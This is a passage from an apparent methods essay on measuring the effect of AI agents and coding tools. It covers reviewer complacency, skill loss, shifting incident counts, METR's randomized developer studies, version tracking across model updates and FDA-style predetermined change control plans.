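Engineers usually get better at working with an agent, but they may also stop checking it carefully. In the earlier example, an engineer rejected 15 of the agent's 20 wrong restarts. If she rejects only 5 after six months of mostly good advice, the number of wrong restarts that go ahead triples from 5 to 15. Shorter reviews and fewer rejections are warning signs, but they could also mean the agent has improved. To tell the difference, the company can put a recommendation it knows is wrong into a practice incident and see whether the engineer catches it.

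Engineers can also lose practice. With a 5% holdback, each of the 12 teams handles about 5 eligible incidents a month without the agent, compared with 100 before. Suppose the engineers' average time per incident rises from 52.8 minutes to 58 while the agent's stays at 48. The measured saving then rises from 4.8 minutes to 10, although the agent has not improved. Ten minutes is a good estimate of what the company would lose per incident by switching the agent off now, but it is about twice what the company gained by adopting it. Regular drills on the same simulated faults would show whether the engineers were slowing down.

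### The measurement changes

An agent can change which incidents are recorded. Suppose 1,000 incidents a month take an average of 60 minutes to resolve. The agent then starts opening incidents for small irregularities that engineers used to ignore, adding 250 a month that take 5 minutes each. The average falls to 49 minutes, although no customer gets a service back any sooner.

The average time per incident can also rise when customers are better off. If 300 of the original 1,000 incidents took only 20 minutes each, and the agent now fixes those faults before anyone opens an incident, the average rises from about 60 minutes to 77 because only the other 700 incidents are recorded.

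Randomly assigning incidents doesn't reveal either change, because both happen before assignment. A sudden change in the number of incidents is one sign of either. A better check is to count the minutes in which the company's automatic test purchases fail, whether or not anyone opened an incident.

### The comparison group changes

Engineers who are supposed to work without the agent may use a chatbot instead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this among the threats to a trial. Suppose the agent saves 10 minutes per incident compared with using no AI, and engineers in the comparison group begin using a chatbot that saves 5 minutes in 40% of their incidents. The measured saving falls to 8 minutes, even though the agent hasn't got worse. The company should still use the 8-minute figure to decide whether to keep the agent, because engineers would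 go on using the chatbot without it. The company can detect the change by asking engineers which tools they used and not penalizing them for their answers.

People may also refuse to work without AI, which led METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, to rethink an experiment. Its first study, in early 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. As METR (2026) explains, it began another in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first study, submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. These are its estimates:

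| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new results "only very weak evidence" of how much the benefit has grown. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

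Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time needed by 5% on eight of them and by 60% on the other two. The average saving is 16%, but if she leaves those two out of the experiment, the measured saving is 5%.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when METR had forbidden using AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that would take longest by hand, the remaining ones make working without AI look quicker than it is.

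METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the time saved. This seems right, but it relies on developers knowing where AI helps them most, and METR's first study found that developers' estimates of the benefit were unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data with assumptions chosen to favour a large benefit and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. This gives some idea of how far selection could have moved the result, but the paper doesn't present it as a best guess.

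METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also allow or forbid AI for each developer's entire workload. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise. AI also changes which tasks people choose to do, so in a later survey METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they create with AI. The survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it relies entirely on the workers' own estimates.

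### Tying an outcome to a version

When an agent keeps changing, the company also has to know which version produced each outcome. *OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a system that recommends Chinese shares. AI agents did most of the work of modifying its software, while people directed them, approved each release and made the final trades.

From March to June 2026, the account lost 14.8% while the market index rose by 5.7%. From July to September, it gained 15.2% while the index fell by 12.5%. Liu and Chen can't tell whether the same model failed and then recovered, or whether any change to the system caused the loss or the gain. Developers changed how the system loaded and combined its predictions during the losing months, and nobody kept a complete record of which version made each recommendation. The dates of the code changes don't show which version was running, because new code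 may go live much later or never.

Liu and Chen propose giving every recommendation an identifier that links to the run that produced it, and from there to permanent copies of the code, settings, model files and inputs. A separate link would show what people then did with the recommendation. The company could keep the same record for each restart. Liu and Chen haven't tested whether their proposal helps in practice, and they point out that knowing the version doesn't show what another version would have achieved.

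### Pin, restart or test the update policy

Pinning one version for the whole test gives the clearest result, but the result soon goes out of date. If the supplier releases a new model every two months, the pinned model will be two releases behind by the end of a five-month test. The supplier may also withdraw it before the test ends.

Restarting the test at each update keeps the versions separate but leaves only two months of data for each. At 600 incidents per group each month, that is 1,200 per group, which gives a margin of error of about 3.2 points. The planned test needed 2,880 per group, so it could not be completed for any version.

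The company can instead treat a declared update policy as the treatment. Liu and Chen argue that results can accumulate across updates if the rules for updating were fixed beforehand, but not if people change the system however they like. The company's policy might be:

| Change | Rule |
|---|---|
| New release of the same model | Adopt it on the first Monday of the month if it passes the fixed fault tests |
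| Correction to the prompt | Make it on the same day, after the same tests |
| Reports on past incidents | Add them automatically and delete them after a year |
| New tool or permission | End this test and begin another |

The test then measures the average effect of following this policy, which is useful if the company plans to keep following it. But the average can hide a bad version. If four versions run for the same length of time and have effects of +4, +4, +4 and −6 points, the average is +1.5 points even though the latest version is doing harm. The company should keep checking each version separately, even though those estimates will be rough.

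Medical regulation already has a version of this arrangement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device. Under a predetermined change control plan, FDA reviews planned changes to an AI-enabled device in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

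- a description of each planned change, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with acceptance criteria set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The current edition, issued in August 2025 (FDA, 2025), recommends but does not require the same three parts. However, a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may face legal action.

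FDA advises manufacturers to include in the plan only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. Releasing an update that fails its acceptance criteria would deviate from the plan and would probably require a new application. Most changes to the plan itself would probably require one too. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one must use the version of the existing device that FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. This guards against small losses adding up, much as the fixed reference version does in Lonkar's proposal.

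The invented company could copy most of this, but a new release of a general-purpose model is hard to describe as a limited and specific change, because the supplier may have altered thousands of behaviours and listed only a few. FDA's approach suits prompt corrections better. For a new model, the company has to rely more on its tests and its holdback.

Arena instead adjusts for drift in its analysis, giving recent sessions more weight so that its leaderboard reflects agents as they are now. If the company did the same and halved the weight of each result every month, its estimate would be at most about as precise as one from three months of equally weighted results, however long it collected data. The estimate would also take time to reflect changes in the agent. If an update changed the true effect from +4 points to −4, the estimate would be 0 after one month, −2 after two and −3 after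 three.
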